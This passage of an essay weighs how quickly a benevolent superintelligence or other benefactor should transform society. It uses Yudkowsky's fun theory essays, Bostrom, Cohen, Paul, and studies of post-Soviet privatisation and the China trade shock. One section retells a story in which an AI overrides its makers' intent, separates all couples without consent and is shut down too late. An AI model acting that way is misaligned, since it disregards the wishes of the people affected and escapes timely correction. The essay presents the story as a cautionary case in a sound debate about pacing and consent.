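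Ten upgrades have 1,013 possible combinations of two or more, far too many to test. But if a woman adds them one at a time and has someone check how she is doing after each, she needs only ten checks, because she never has to test a combination she doesn't use. If something goes wrong, she knows which step to undo. Her pace depends on how long problems take to appear: she can finish in a year if they appear within a month, but needs fifty years if they take five. This is a good reason to go slowly, and it concerns coping. It also applies to reforming a town, where side effects may take even longer to appear.

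### Offers people might be better without

In *Harmful Options*, Yudkowsky argued that a new option can harm even someone who is free to refuse it, because real people have to spend effort comparing options. An ideally rational person could ignore a bad one. He also noted that losses tend to hurt 2 to 2.5 times as much as equal gains please. Someone who picks one dessert from a menu of fourteen gives up thirteen others, instead of the one they would give up on a menu of two.

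The evidence for this is shaky. Yudkowsky drew on the research behind *The Paradox of Choice*, by the psychologist Barry Schwartz, without having read the book, and a reader later pointed to research that found no significant effect. His other example does not depend on this research. He imagined a computer game with a long, difficult route to the goal and an always-visible corridor that skips every enemy and gives the same rewards. Even a player who never takes the corridor may enjoy the game less, because she knows during every fight that she doesn't have to fight. One reader had found this in *Deus Ex: Human Revolution*, where ventilation shafts bypass almost every obstacle.

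The corridor would spoil the game just as much if it took a century to build, so a slower pace wouldn't solve this problem, though it could make choosing easier. Another reader observed that people have to try new options now and then in case they are missing something, and that this takes effort even when they go back to what they had. A person can probably keep up with one new option a month, but someone who gets a thousand on the same morning can't, and may choose badly or stop looking.

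"Devil's Offers", which Yudkowsky published on the same day, is about options that are dangerous to accept. MinibearRex (2013), in *[SEQ RERUN] Devil's Offers*, reposted a summary of the worry that one failure of resolve in a lifetime could leave a person permanently addicted or with a badly edited brain. Yudkowsky took his example from John C. Wright's novel *The Golden Age*, where machines called Sophotechs will give adults almost any power they want and the law forbids no peaceful act. If a man in the novel deletes his own judgement in a rash moment, nobody may restore it against his will.

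Yudkowsky preferred a world where people could still acquire such powers, but only through their own strength. A woman who wanted to edit her brain would have to study neuroscience until she could do it herself. For the most dangerous powers, she might even have to make the discoveries without a textbook. By then she might be clever enough to decide against using them. This ties new powers to each person's own growth, which suits people who adapt at very different speeds.

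It suits some people badly, such as a woman with severe depression who might need a change to her brain but be too ill to study anything. A benefactor could treat her without giving her the general power to edit minds, much as a doctor can give a patient morphine without giving her access to the pharmacy.

Yudkowsky admitted that he had once thought a benevolent superintelligence should offer people lots of options and do as they asked. He had avoided questioning this because he feared what others would say if he defended the alternative. He now accepted that such an AI might leave some choices out. Readers of *Harmful Options* discussed the economist Robin Hanson's question of whom to trust with removing choices. One replied that adults can rarely justify doing this to other adults, though parents do it to children. Another found the discussion "deeply creepy" coming from someone who planned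 to build an AI that would take over the world. A real difficulty is that people cannot complain about a missing option if they have never heard of it.

### Help that does too much

A strong helper can also break the connection between what people do and what happens to them. In *Free to Optimize*, Yudkowsky imagined an AI whose goal is for a man to have at least $1,000,000. It predicts that he will earn $999,750 by his own efforts, so it gives him $250. He seems to have made 99.975 per cent of the money himself, but if the AI would have made up any shortfall, he would have had the million without working. An AI that gave him a flat $1,000,000 and then left him alone would have helped him far more and controlled him less, since every dollar he then earned would be extra.

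Even if the first AI paid its $250 in instalments over twenty years, the man's efforts would count for just as little. If he wants to run his own life, he needs a limit on how closely the AI steers the outcome, which a limit on the speed of change would not provide.

Yudkowsky's point about the law, by contrast, does depend on pace. Courts often follow earlier decisions even when later judges know better. He had thought this was only respect for the past until he learned that it lets people predict the law and plan around it. A merchant who signs a ten-year contract needs the rules to mean in year nine what they meant at the start. This argument is about people's ability to cope with change, and it supports the stable background rules that Yudkowsky had suggested in 2004. It is a reason to limit how often rules change more than how much they change, since one large reform with long notice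 may be easier to plan for than a hundred small ones.

A reader doubted that people could follow the improved rules, because rules that protect what people care about might be so complicated that they amounted to a mind. The reader thought living under them could feel like living under a friendly monster. Someone replied that people can predict judges, even though judges' reasoning is also complicated, because people and judges reason in similar ways, but conceded that a mind smarter than a human's would be harder to predict.

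*Amputation of Destiny* applies the worry about self-direction to the Culture, a rich and free civilisation in the novels of Iain M. Banks. Superintelligent machines called Minds run its ships and cities. Yudkowsky compared them with Aslan, the lion in the Narnia stories, who defeats the White Witch while four children merely accompany him. People in the Culture want to feel useful, but a Mind could do any of their good works better and faster. A reader called conscious bob objected that people leave and join the Culture all the time. The freedom to leave is a real safeguard, though people who use it may have to leave their friends behind.

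Yudkowsky imagined someone asking why people should wait if the galaxy will eventually have Minds in it. His answer concerned people already alive. He did not want the future to begin with "six billion faces being casually stepped on", and these people could grow into Minds themselves at a "eudaimonic rate", one that lets them live well along the way. People created later could start out as Minds, or have a temperament that did not mind being outclassed. Only the present population would have to watch someone else take over the story they were in the middle of. This harm comes from the transition and would largely disappear if the change were slow enough.

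The first reader to comment argued that, among six billion people, the best rate for at least one of them will be extremely fast. That person will become a Mind long before the others and could then make everyone else's efforts as pointless as any machine could. The AI could hold the person back, but the reader thought it odd to restrict someone's intelligence because others were not ready for it. Yudkowsky had suggested keeping superintelligences away from the places where ordinary people live. The same could apply to a person who became one, but her friends would then lose her in order to keep control of their world.

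### Failed Utopia #4-2

Yudkowsky put several of these problems into a short story, "Failed Utopia #4-2". Stephen Grass wakes in a stone cell to find his body younger, a lost fingertip restored and his wedding ring gone. The most beautiful woman he has ever met is with him, and she came into existence five minutes earlier. A wizened figure appears and explains that it is an AI. Its maker wanted people to be happy and gave it 107 precautions, including never wanting to lie or tamper with anyone's mind. It then grew up in about three hours, sooner than its maker expected.

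The AI has concluded that men and women can't make each other as happy as partners designed for the purpose could, so it has moved all the men to Mars and all the women to a distant place of their own. It has also ended ageing and prevented lethal violence, and it expects people to be considerably happier "starting around a week from now". Stephen could see his wife Helen again once people have rebuilt science and learned to travel between planets. This will take decades, and the AI predicts she will not stay faithful.

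Stephen asks the AI to die. One of its precautions is to die once 90 per cent of humanity has asked it to, and 89.8 per cent have. Moments later it is gone, but everything it has done stays in place.

This may well be help on the welfare reading, since people are healthy, no longer age, and will soon be happier than before, but it is a disaster on the agency reading. Several readers thought it was a great improvement on the present, and one asked why a few decades apart mattered. Another replied that the most horrifying part was that people would be too happy by then to want to reunite. About four years later, in a comment addressed to their earlier self, that reader judged it a large gain overall, in the sense that the winners could compensate the losers. Someone else pointed out that she would still miss her father.

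If the AI had moved the men to Mars over a hundred years, Stephen might still have lost Helen, and he would still have objected, but he would have had a chance to stop it. The precaution worked as written once nine-tenths of humanity wanted the AI gone, which was too late to prevent anything. Over a century, opposition would probably have passed that threshold before the AI had separated most couples. Slow change can be valuable because it gives people time to veto it, even when it does not make the change any easier to live with.

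One reader asked what was wrong with reaching such a world in small steps, even if people would refuse to jump there. As with Armstrong's series of selves, each step could change the people who might object to the next. The problem is worse when a superintelligence chooses the steps, since it could pick the ones most likely to change a person's mind. People would then need to know where the steps are leading and be able to stop at any of them.

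### A good future should be strange

Stephen is horrified, but anyone who saw a good future might be too. In "Eutopia is Scary" ("eutopia" means a good place), Yudkowsky returned to his 2004 argument that a better future is bound to shock us, this time with Benjamin Franklin as the visitor to the modern world. If an imagined future contains nothing disturbing, its author has probably failed to imagine moral progress.

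A full explanation would relieve some of Franklin's horror, but not Stephen's. The AI admits he is "not mistaken in any real sense", and it knows people would have wanted it built differently, but it wasn't made to care. Giving him more time to understand the change would not answer his objection.

### People who cannot wait

In another of the essays, Yudkowsky preferred a world where people know good surprises are coming, but not what they are, to one where they know everything in advance. A reader said that holding good things back so people would enjoy them more later was "ersatz fun". The reader wanted everything now, and said there were already enough real obstacles to that, so there was no need to create artificial ones.

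This objection is strongest when people are suffering. If a benefactor reduces a man's constant pain by 2 per cent a year, the pain will take about 34 years to halve. Nobody would call this kind, even though the improvement is steady, as it should be according to the treadmill argument.

Yudkowsky recommended gradual improvement only for life after rescue. In *Amputation of Destiny* he treated rescue as a separate kind of goal, in which "you rescue them as fast as possible, and then you're done". The psychological research fits this fairly well. *The Five Tools of Hedonic Design*, a blog post on the hedonic treadmill, notes that researchers have refined the idea and that escaping poverty does make people happier. The accident victims had also not fully got used to their injuries. So the case for spreading gains over time is weakest for the people who need help most.

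Some cases are hard to classify because they are both rescue and improvement. The cure for ageing was one. A sudden end to poverty would be another, since it would rescue hundreds of millions of people and change prices and jobs for everyone else.

Yudkowsky also asked what would give life meaning once there was nobody left to rescue. Bostrom took up much the same question in *Deep Utopia* (2024), which imagines that advanced technology has arrived safely and solved people's practical problems. Most of the book is about that end state rather than how fast to get there, but one of Bostrom's suggestions, artificial purpose, bears on the pace. People could take on goals that they can reach only through their own efforts, like a climber who refuses a helicopter ride to the summit. If such goals can make a life worth living, a benefactor need not hold back useful help just to leave people something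 to do.

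## 2003 to 2014: philosophers on transition, delay and attachment to the present

In the essays on fun, Yudkowsky mostly imagined a good future that had already begun. Academic philosophers were meanwhile arguing about how to get from the present to something better. They disagreed about how much would be lost by starting late, and about whether people may turn down a better world because they are attached to this one.

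### Ten trillion lives a second

Bostrom's fable of the dragon is about people who die while a cure is delayed, whereas Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, counts the people who would never be born because humanity delayed settling space. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10¹³ stars. If each star could support ten billion people, the supercluster could hold 10²³ at a time. If each person lived for a century, humanity would lose 10²³ possible lives for every century it put off settling there, or more than ten trillion a second. This was Bostrom's cautious estimate. He thought that computers powered by a star could simulate far more people than its planets could feed, which would raise the loss to about 10²⁹ lives a second.

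Bostrom concluded that someone who wants there to be as many good lives as possible, whenever they are lived, should put safety first, even though she would seem to have an overwhelming reason to hurry. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people can change the length of a delay only by years or decades. If the settled future would last a billion years, a one-year delay loses a billionth of it and extinction loses all of it. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point is then worth a delay of 10 million years. The argument covers every existential risk, meaning extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Astronomical waste* notes that people who use the phrase now usually mean the loss from failing to expand, rather than from expanding late.

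Bostrom's argument supports going slowly if that makes survival more likely, but it gives almost no weight to whether people can cope. Suppose a one-second delay would spare everyone alive when he wrote, about six billion people, a transition that would otherwise ruin their lives, but would make nobody safer. By Bostrom's figures, the delay would also mean losing ten trillion possible lives, over 1,600 times as many, so a utilitarian who counts possible lives should reject it. Many people will take that as a reason to doubt this way of counting.

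Such a utilitarian still values coping as a means to safety, because a frightened and disorganised population might start a war. A century's pause takes up a ten-millionth of a billion years, so it is justified if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than 0.00001 percentage points. It is a mistake if it raises the risk by more than that, perhaps by giving someone time to build a superweapon.

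Once a benevolent superintelligence has made the future secure, further caution adds no safety and every second of delay is a pure loss, yet that is also when people would have the most change to cope with. A benefactor could avoid this conflict by sending ships to other stars immediately and letting Earth change slowly, since an empty galaxy has no inhabitants who would need to adjust.

Bostrom reached a different result for a "person-affecting" utilitarian, who cares about people who already exist or will exist whatever she does. For her, extinction is bad because it shortens existing lives, by perhaps 40 years on average. She has to weigh that against the deaths from old age during a delay, and Bostrom thought this should lead her to emphasise speed. As a rough calculation, one percentage point of extinction risk is 60 million expected deaths out of six billion people. At Yudkowsky's figure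 of 150,000 deaths a day, 60 million people die in about 13 months. If faster progress would have prevented all those deaths, a longer delay to reduce the risk by one point would lose more lives than it saved. A utilitarian who also counts possible future people would accept a delay of 10 million years for the same reduction. The 13-month figure overstates the case for speed because it counts a death at ninety the same as a death at nine. Distress from a hurried transition would also matter to the person-affecting utilitarian, since existing people would suffer it, but Bostrom left it out of the comparison.

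### The reversal test

A person who objects to a fast change may simply dislike change. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006), both philosophers at Oxford, proposed a way to check for this. They imagined a safe and affordable treatment that would make people more intelligent. Critics of such treatments had warned that people would get bored sooner, compete harder or invent worse weapons. Bostrom and Ord suspected that many of these critics had status quo bias, an irrational preference for an option because it keeps things as they are.

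The bias seems to be common. In a survey they cite, Californian electricity customers chose among six combinations of price and reliability. Of the customers who had a reliable supply, 60.2 per cent wanted to keep it, and 5.7 per cent preferred the cheaper, less reliable service that another group had. In that group, 58.3 per cent wanted to keep theirs, and 5.8 per cent wanted the more reliable one.

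The reversal test applies to someone who thinks that raising a quantity, such as intelligence, would do more harm than good. If she thinks that lowering it would also be bad, she is claiming that the present level is better than the levels on either side. Most levels aren't, so it would be quite a coincidence if the present one were. She owes an explanation of why the present level is best, or at least why it is best to stay there. If she can't give one, Bostrom and Ord think we should suspect bias.

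Someone who opposes changing a thing in either direction can sometimes justify keeping it as it is. Evolution has probably settled on a good size for the human heart relative to the body, for example. Transition costs can also be a legitimate reason. Few people doubt that metric units are better than American ones, but replacing every road sign and machine tool could cost the United States more than it gained, so a person can oppose the switch without claiming that feet and inches are best. Bostrom and Ord accepted the same reason for opposing a treatment that would make everyone four inches taller, because clothes, buildings and vehicles suit people's present heights and the treatment has no obvious benefit to offset the expense.

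They thought people exaggerated these costs in the case of intelligence. Schools might need new curricula, but they already rewrite them for trivial reasons. The transition would happen once, and the benefits would be permanent. This is a fair point about a single reform, but it is much weaker for a benefactor who keeps making improvements, because a country that changed its units of measurement every year would pay for new road signs every year.

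### Poison in the water

Adding up every transition cost and comparing the total with a permanent gain is hard, so people fall back on intuition, and the bias can return. Bostrom and Ord designed the double reversal test for this problem. In the test, a chemical that nobody can remove has got into the water supply and will cause mild brain damage. Scientists have a gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to cancel the damage. Surely people should take it.

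Many years later, the chemical is about to vanish from the water. The therapy is permanent, so as people's brains recover they will become more intelligent than they were before the poisoning. They could prevent this by adding more poison, which would be absurd. But leaving the water alone has the same result as giving the therapy to a healthy population. Bostrom and Ord concluded that if leaving the water alone is good, there is a strong case that giving healthy people the therapy is good too.

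When the chemical leaves the water, schools and families face the same adjustments that an ordinary enhancement would have caused. Someone who refuses to poison the water has therefore already judged the benefits to be worth those adjustments. She also had no obvious status quo to favour, because intelligence would rise unless someone interfered to keep it at its old level.

In the story, people "recover gradually" after the poison is gone. Someone who welcomes that recovery has therefore accepted the drawbacks of a slow rise in intelligence, but not those of the sudden rise that a treatment might cause.

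The story can easily be changed to cover this. In the new version, the chemical will disappear tonight and everyone will wake up far more intelligent, in schools and jobs that no longer suit them. Would it be reasonable to put a shrinking dose back in the water for a year, as a doctor tapers a patient off a drug? Someone who says yes wants a slower improvement even when the fast one would happen by itself, so her caution is probably more than status quo bias. Someone who says no, but insists on phasing in a treatment with the same effect, needs to explain why the two cases differ.

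Pace is also a quantity, so the first reversal test applies to it directly. Someone who thinks change should go no faster than it does today passes the test if she would like it to go slower. Bostrom and Ord thought the philosopher Michael Sandel might pass a similar test, because he seems to want parents to have less influence over their children's traits than they have now. Someone who thinks both faster and slower change would be worse has to explain why today's pace is right. She could answer that schools, careers and laws have adjusted to it. That may be true, but people could have said the same of almost any pace they were used to.

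Neither test is decisive for the changes that matter most here. Bostrom and Ord admit in a footnote that the verdict is less definite when a change is very large, because a peak is more likely to lie within a wide range than a narrow one. Clarke (2016) argues that the reversal test is useful in fewer circumstances than they thought, and that they missed one way of meeting the burden of proof. Still, the tests are useful because they require a defender of the pacing constraint to name the harms of going faster, which Toffler largely failed to do.

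### Keeping what is already here

In *Rescuing conservatism*, the political philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) defended a bias towards keeping valuable things even when something more valuable could replace them. He thought a person can value a thing as the particular thing it is, apart from how much value it contains, and can also value it because of its connection with her. He also thought people must accept some things as given. These reasons have little to do with the difficulty of transition. Cohen was a socialist and did not want to protect unjust laws.

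*The Question of Conservatism* (2008), a post on a philosophy blog, quotes Cohen's admission that "conservatives sacrifice value in order not to sacrifice things that have value". The post imagines Bob, who cherishes a Tintoretto painting that other people think is not as good as a Picasso. A utilitarian would advise against destroying the painting because Bob cherishes it. Cohen would also want to save it for its own sake, even if nobody was attached to it.

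Nearly everyone shares this attitude to some extent, at least towards people. A man who would exchange his wife at any moment for someone similar but slightly better would be a bad husband, even if the divorce cost him nothing.

Cohen's argument is a poor basis for limiting the pace of change, though. He objects to the loss of the existing thing, and if a restorer paints over the Tintoretto at one square inch a year, the painting is still lost. Going slowly helps only if it lets people find a way to keep the old thing alongside the new one.

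Cohen also declined to say how much weight his reason should carry. In an early draft quoted in Harry (2007), *The Truth in Conservatism*, he says that philosophers like him care more about which ingredients go into a cake than about the proportions. Harry replied that the relative importance of values is surely a philosophical question too. It is the main question for a benefactor. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, suggests treating the bias as a multiplier, so that a moderate conservative might count a familiar thing at 1.2 times its real value. An old market hall worth 100 would then count as 120, and the conservative would refuse to replace it with something worth 115 but would accept something worth 130.

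A superintelligence would presumably offer improvements much larger than 20 per cent, so a moderate bias would rarely stop it. It might replace a town's market, school, songs and street plan with versions that are each 30 per cent better. Each replacement passes when the town considers it separately, but together they leave nothing that anyone recognises. To prevent this, the bias would have to apply to the town as a whole as well as to its parts, and Cohen gave no rule for that.

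### A reply to Cohen

Quigley agrees that people should keep some bias towards what they have but disagrees about the reason. One difficulty, which he takes from the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, is that caring about particular things doesn't by itself favour existing ones. A painter may care about each picture as an individual thing and still destroy one to make another. Jacob Nebel raised a further problem, using the example of All Souls, Cohen's Oxford college. If someone had destroyed it yesterday for the sake of something very slightly better, a conservative who could bring it back by pressing a button would surely want to. But Cohen's principle gives no reason to do so, because it protects only what exists.

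Quigley argues instead that people become attached to the things that make up their lives, and that breaking an attachment hurts. A person can usually replace a valued thing, but only after grief and a period of transition. He defends the tendency to form attachments by arguing that someone who always looks for improvements and takes nothing as given is likely to be miserable, even if most of the improvements succeed.

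On this account, pace matters a good deal because attachments to lost things fade as people grow attached to their replacements. A benefactor who replaces one thing at a time gives people a chance to recover, while one who replaces everything at once also removes whatever might have comforted them. The account also implies that a benefactor should keep the old thing recoverable for some years, until people would no longer press the button. The account doesn't protect every attachment equally. Quigley thinks it hurts people to lose an unjust law they are attached to, and that this harm counts morally, but justice can still require the change.

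*Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021) points out that consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, can also reply by treating historical significance as part of a thing's value. A perfect copy of an old market hall has a different history from the original, so someone who prefers the original may be choosing the more valuable building. This explains many of Cohen's cases, but not a preference for keeping something whose replacement is better even after counting the original's history.

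Cohen's view can look like status quo bias. In an experiment that Bostrom and Ord describe, students were randomly given either a decorated mug or a bar of chocolate and could then swap. About 90 per cent kept what they had, although around half should have preferred the other item. But Bostrom and Ord allow that the students may have formed an attachment, in which case keeping the mug was not irrational. They also accept that people's emotional reactions are among the consequences of a change. They can therefore count Quigley's reason for caution as a transition cost, but not Cohen's, because his would apply even to a painting nobody loved. *Warrants to conserve (2021)* proposes that certain qualities of a thing directly justify keeping it, and its abstract presents this as a way to avoid the dispute about bias.

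### Thanks afterwards

Quigley imagines somebody who has spent years designing a dream home. A benefactor builds them a different, slightly better house instead, and can reliably predict that they will come to prefer it. Quigley thinks this would still be disrespectful. Many people would expect the owner's eventual gratitude to justify it, and a benefactor who changes things too fast is likely to use the same defence.

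In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster gave a reason for distrusting that gratitude. In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Elster called preferences adaptive when people come to want less of what they can't have, without noticing why. They can just as easily come to like what they can't escape. He distinguished this from deliberately training oneself to want different things.

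Elster applied the idea to the Industrial Revolution in Britain. Villagers may have been fairly content with rural life because they knew no other. In the towns they may have learned to want more than they could get, and so become less satisfied, yet still have had no wish to go back. Their answer would differ depending on whether they were asked before or after the move, and either answer may only reflect where they were living. This weakens the case for letting people's earlier preferences block a change, as well as the benefactor's case for relying on their later thanks.

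The philosopher L. A. Paul made the difficulty worse in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Some experiences teach people what something is like when nothing else could, as when a person who has never seen colour sees red. Some also change what a person cares about most. Paul's main example of an experience that does both is having a first child. In another example, you have the chance to become a vampire. All your friends have done it and say they love it, but that you can't understand it as a human. Their enthusiasm isn't much help, because becoming a vampire may have caused it.

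Paul argued that a person can't make such a choice in the usual way, by imagining each outcome and picking the one she would prefer, because she can't imagine one of the outcomes and the choice may replace the preferences she is using to decide. One objection is that we can look at how satisfied people like her turn out to be, as we do with new parents. This is useful evidence, but she can't learn from averages which kind of parent she will be, and the experience has already changed the people who report being satisfied.

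Attachment also helps explain why people are grateful for changes that were not especially good for them. In a 2009 paper, the philosopher Elizabeth Harman discussed parents who decide against giving their deaf baby a treatment that would let him hear. They will probably be glad of their decision later, because they will love the person he has become. Their gladness is reasonable, but it doesn't show that they chose well, since they would have loved the hearing child too. People in a remade world would likewise form friendships and habits they didn't want to lose. On Quigley's account, they would have a good reason to keep the new world even if the benefactor had been wrong to create it.

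People may still be able to judge some changes. Elster suggested a way to distinguish learning from adaptation. Suppose a woman from the country moves to a city and comes to prefer it. If she moves back and soon prefers the country again, her preference just depends on where she lives, but if she still prefers the city, she has probably learned something. A benefactor could use this test by changing some places before others and letting people move freely between them. That would produce better evidence than changing every place slowly at the same rate, because people's wants can adapt to slow change as well as to fast change, and after a slow change there may be nobody left who remembers the alternative well.

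Paul proposes that a person facing a transformative choice can decide whether she wants to discover what the new life is like and who she would become. This makes sense for someone choosing for herself, but not for a benefactor who changes everyone's surroundings overnight, because people have to make that decision for themselves. Her argument therefore supports asking people first, even when they can't know exactly what they are agreeing to.

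### What this means for the ageing cure

In discussing healthy lifespan, Bostrom and Ord cite the US President's Council on Bioethics, which worried in 2003 that much longer lives might be worth less, but said it would not want to shorten lives either. The Council could answer that longer lives would disrupt pensions and careers. A version of the altered water story is a hard test of that answer. If something in the air had always caused ageing and was about to clear, hardly anyone would pump it back in for ten years to protect the pension funds. People would let the air clear and try to save the pensions. On this test, delaying the cure looks like bias, even if slowing some of its social effects does not.

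Cohen's argument gives a reason to support the cure as well as a reason to oppose it. It seems to count against the cure because it favours keeping inheritance and the familiar stages of life, at least where they are valuable. But the woman of 88 is also a particular valuable thing that already exists. Ageing will destroy her, and other people will be born to take her place. A conservative in Cohen's sense has a strong reason to object to that, even if the newcomers would be happier than she is.

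He would disagree with the utilitarian who counts possible lives. She cares little whether the cure comes this year or in fifty years, as long as the total number of good lives stays the same and the risk of extinction does not rise. She would let the 88-year-old die for a tiny gain in safety, while the person-affecting utilitarian would agree to wait only for a far larger gain.

Elster's argument raises a doubt about people who say they don't want to live longer, because everyone who has ever said so expected to die anyway. They may have stopped wanting a longer life because they thought they couldn't have one, like the fox who decided the grapes were sour. But if they take the cure and are delighted two hundred years later, that may be adaptation too. Paul's distinction separates the health the cure offers from the extra centuries. An old woman knows what it is like to be healthy, so she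 can judge that part of the offer quite well, but nobody knows what it is like to be four hundred. A benefactor who wants to act on people's informed wishes can therefore give her health now, but will have to wait to learn what she thinks of living for centuries.

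## 2009 to 2025: evidence from fast reforms and models of the best pace

Bostrom and Ord asked critics of fast change to name its harms. Some of those harms may date from the 1990s, when governments in several parts of the world remade their economies within a few years, mostly hoping to make people richer. Researchers have since tried to measure how much harm the speed of those reforms did. Economists have also tried to work out how fast a beneficial change should go when the people it displaces need time to find new work.

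### Selling the state's companies

After communism collapsed in Europe, governments had to decide how quickly to privatise thousands of state-owned companies. Many reformers wanted to move fast because they expected private owners to run the companies better and feared that a later government would reverse a slow programme. Many people died early in the same years, and working-age men were the worst affected. *The effect of rapid privatisation on mortality in mono-industrial towns* (Azarova, Irdam and colleagues, 2017) cites an estimate of 7 million extra premature deaths in the post-Soviet states between 1990 and 1995, 4 million of them in Russia.

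Stuckler, King and McKee (2009), in *Mass privatisation and the post-communist mortality crisis*, examined whether fast privatisation was partly to blame for the crisis by comparing death rates among men aged 15 to 59 across the post-communist countries from 1989 to 2002. They counted a country as a mass privatiser if it transferred at least a quarter of its large state companies to private owners within two years, using vouchers and giveaways to company insiders. After they adjusted for income, price and trade liberalisation, and initial conditions, mass privatisation was associated with a short-term rise of 12.8 per cent in the men's death rate (95 per cent confidence interval 7.9 to 17.7).

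Mass privatisation was also associated with a 56 per cent rise in male unemployment, which the researchers thought might explain some of the deaths. The link with mortality was weaker where more people belonged to a social organisation. In countries where over 45 per cent did, the estimated rise in mortality was 3.4 per cent, too small to distinguish from zero. If this is right, how fast people can adapt depends partly on how well connected they are to one another, and a benefactor might be able to help them adapt faster.

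The economist John Earle and the political scientist Scott Gehlbach tried to reproduce the result and couldn't. They looked only at the former Soviet Union, because the original paper had found no such link in central and eastern Europe. In *Did Mass Privatisation Really Increase Post-Communist Mortality?*, Earle and Gehlbach (2010) made three changes to the analysis. They recoded one of the two measures of privatisation because it didn't match its published description, allowed a year or two for a policy to affect deaths, and allowed each country its own long-term trend in mortality. Any one of these changes weakened the link considerably, and any two removed it. With a two-year lag and national trends, privatisation even appeared to lower mortality. In a longer working paper, *Mass Privatisation and the Post-Communist Mortality Crisis*, Earle and Gehlbach (2010) also found no sign that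 privatisation raised deaths in Russia's regions in the early 1990s, and little support for the idea that it raised deaths by increasing unemployment.

The coding problem counts against the original paper, but the adjustment for trends is more debatable. If reforms kept pushing deaths up through the 1990s, allowing for a national trend removes part of the effect researchers are trying to measure. Still, there was good reason to adjust, since Soviet death rates had already been changing for other reasons. *Geographical divides in male premature mortality in the CEE–FSU European region*, a 2026 study, attributes a sharp fall in deaths in the mid-1980s to Mikhail Gorbachev's campaign against alcohol. Deaths were rising again by the late 1980s, before mass privatisation began.

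The same study puts premature deaths among Russian men at 1,113 per 100,000 in 1990 and 1,875 in 1994, a rise of 68 per cent. Even if Stuckler and his colleagues were right, mass privatisation would account for less than a fifth of that rise, by a very rough estimate, though that would still be a large number of deaths.

Another weakness of national figures is that a country's death rate may rise along with privatisation even though the men who die aren't the ones whose companies were privatised. Azarova and her colleagues mention this, citing the critique *Did Mass Privatisation really increase post-Communist male mortality?* (Gerry, Mickiewicz and Nikoloski, 2010).

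### Twenty towns with one employer

Azarova and colleagues collected information about individual men and women in 20 towns in European Russia, each with 5,000 to 100,000 people and one dominant employer. In ten of the towns, the main company had passed at least 90 per cent of its shares to private owners within two years. In the other ten, the figure was under 50 per cent. The researchers paired fast towns with slow ones that had started with similar death rates, pollution, income and alcohol poisoning, and were alike in several other respects.

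In 2014 and 2015, interviewers visited homes in these towns and asked nearly 14,000 people about their parents, siblings and partners, including whether they were alive. The main comparison covered 12,086 men. Between 1992 and 1998, 10.6 per cent of the men in the fast towns died, against 9.3 per cent in the slow ones. After adjusting for age, education, occupation, poverty, marriage, smoking and drinking, the researchers estimated that the death rate was 13 per cent higher in the fast towns, with an uncertainty range of 1 to 26 per cent. Other versions of the calculation gave figures up to 21 per cent. The estimates for women were similar, but most were unreliable because too few women died.

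Two checks make these results more convincing. From 1985 to 1991, before any sales took place, death rates in the two groups of towns did not differ. They also did not differ among relatives who had lived elsewhere for much of the 1990s. So the fast towns probably weren't just less healthy places, or full of families who drank more.

The study has the usual problems of relying on memories from twenty years earlier, and it left out people who had moved away. It isn't an independent confirmation, since Stuckler, King and McKee co-wrote it. The slow towns may also have privatised less, not just more slowly, because a company that sold 5 per cent of its shares each year would count as slow and would still belong mostly to the state in 1998. The gap in death rates persisted from 1999 to 2006, which could mean that the transition did lasting damage or that the fast towns reached a worse end state.

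Even so, the study makes it fairly likely that selling the main company quickly led to deaths in towns like these. One reason may be that the company often provided housing, health care, nurseries, canteens and holidays, which ended when it changed hands. Local councils were supposed to take these services over but had too little money. A sale that an official in Moscow might have seen as a change of ownership could close a town's clinic and nursery in the same year. Ogburn would have advised funding the council first, which would have delayed the sale only until the new services were set up.

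### Chinese imports and American towns

American politicians who favoured opening trade with China expected cheaper goods and a more productive economy, and many economists expected workers in the industries that shrank to move to others. David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson tested this in *The China Syndrome* (2013) by comparing parts of the United States whose industries faced more or less Chinese competition. The more exposed areas lost manufacturing jobs and had higher unemployment, lower wages and more people outside the labour force. In *The China Shock* (2016), a review of the evidence, the same economists reported that these effects lasted at least a decade. By a related estimate, someone who had worked in an exposed industry earned about half a year's pay less in total from 1992 to 2007 than a similar worker elsewhere.

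In *Places versus People* (2025), Autor, Dorn, Hanson and two co-authors followed workers and areas up to 2019. After 2010, employment in the exposed areas more than fully recovered, although the share of the population in work stayed low. But most of the former factory workers did not move into the new jobs. Those jobs went to young adults, many of whom had still been at school when the factories closed, and to immigrants taking their first American job. Contrary to textbook predictions, the former manufacturing workers did not move away in large numbers, and they never fully recovered their lost earnings.

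A town can therefore adapt to a change that many of its people never adapt to. Someone judging by the town's employment figures would conclude that ten or fifteen years was enough, but that was the rest of a working life for a man who was fifty when the factory closed. Polanyi's example of the villagers and the wool trade overlooks the same difference, because it assumes that the new trade hires the people who lost their old livelihood rather than the children of other families.

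Whether the trade helped depends on how one adds up its effects. *Optimal Gradualism* (Lehr and Restrepo, 2024) estimates that Chinese imports made most American workers about 0.6 per cent better off, and made the 1.6 per cent of workers they displaced 10 to 12 per cent worse off. If a percentage point counts the same for every worker, the gains were over three times the losses. The winners could easily have compensated the losers, but they hardly did. The federal programme for workers displaced by trade paid less than one extra cent for every dollar of earnings lost, according to an earlier estimate that Lehr and Restrepo cite.

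### Sudden money

Some sudden improvements seem to do people no harm. In a 2020 study, Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini surveyed Swedish lottery players between 5 and 22 years after a draw, and compared winners of large prizes with players who had had the same chance of winning. The winners were more satisfied with their lives, and the difference had not faded after more than a decade. The effects on happiness and mental health were smaller, but the winners were not unhappier on average.

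This is much better evidence than the early lottery studies that Yudkowsky cited for the hedonic treadmill, the best known of which interviewed 22 winners. It also counts against Toffler's claim that change is bad for people simply because it is large and sudden.

Money is an unusually easy gift to absorb, though. A lottery winner can leave it in the bank and change her life as slowly as she likes, while the shops, the courts and her job stay the same. If every Swede won on the same night, prices would rise and most of the benefit would disappear. The study suggests that a benefactor can safely give people something all at once if they can store it and decide when to use it, but it provides much less evidence about changing the place they live in.

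### Taxing a good technology

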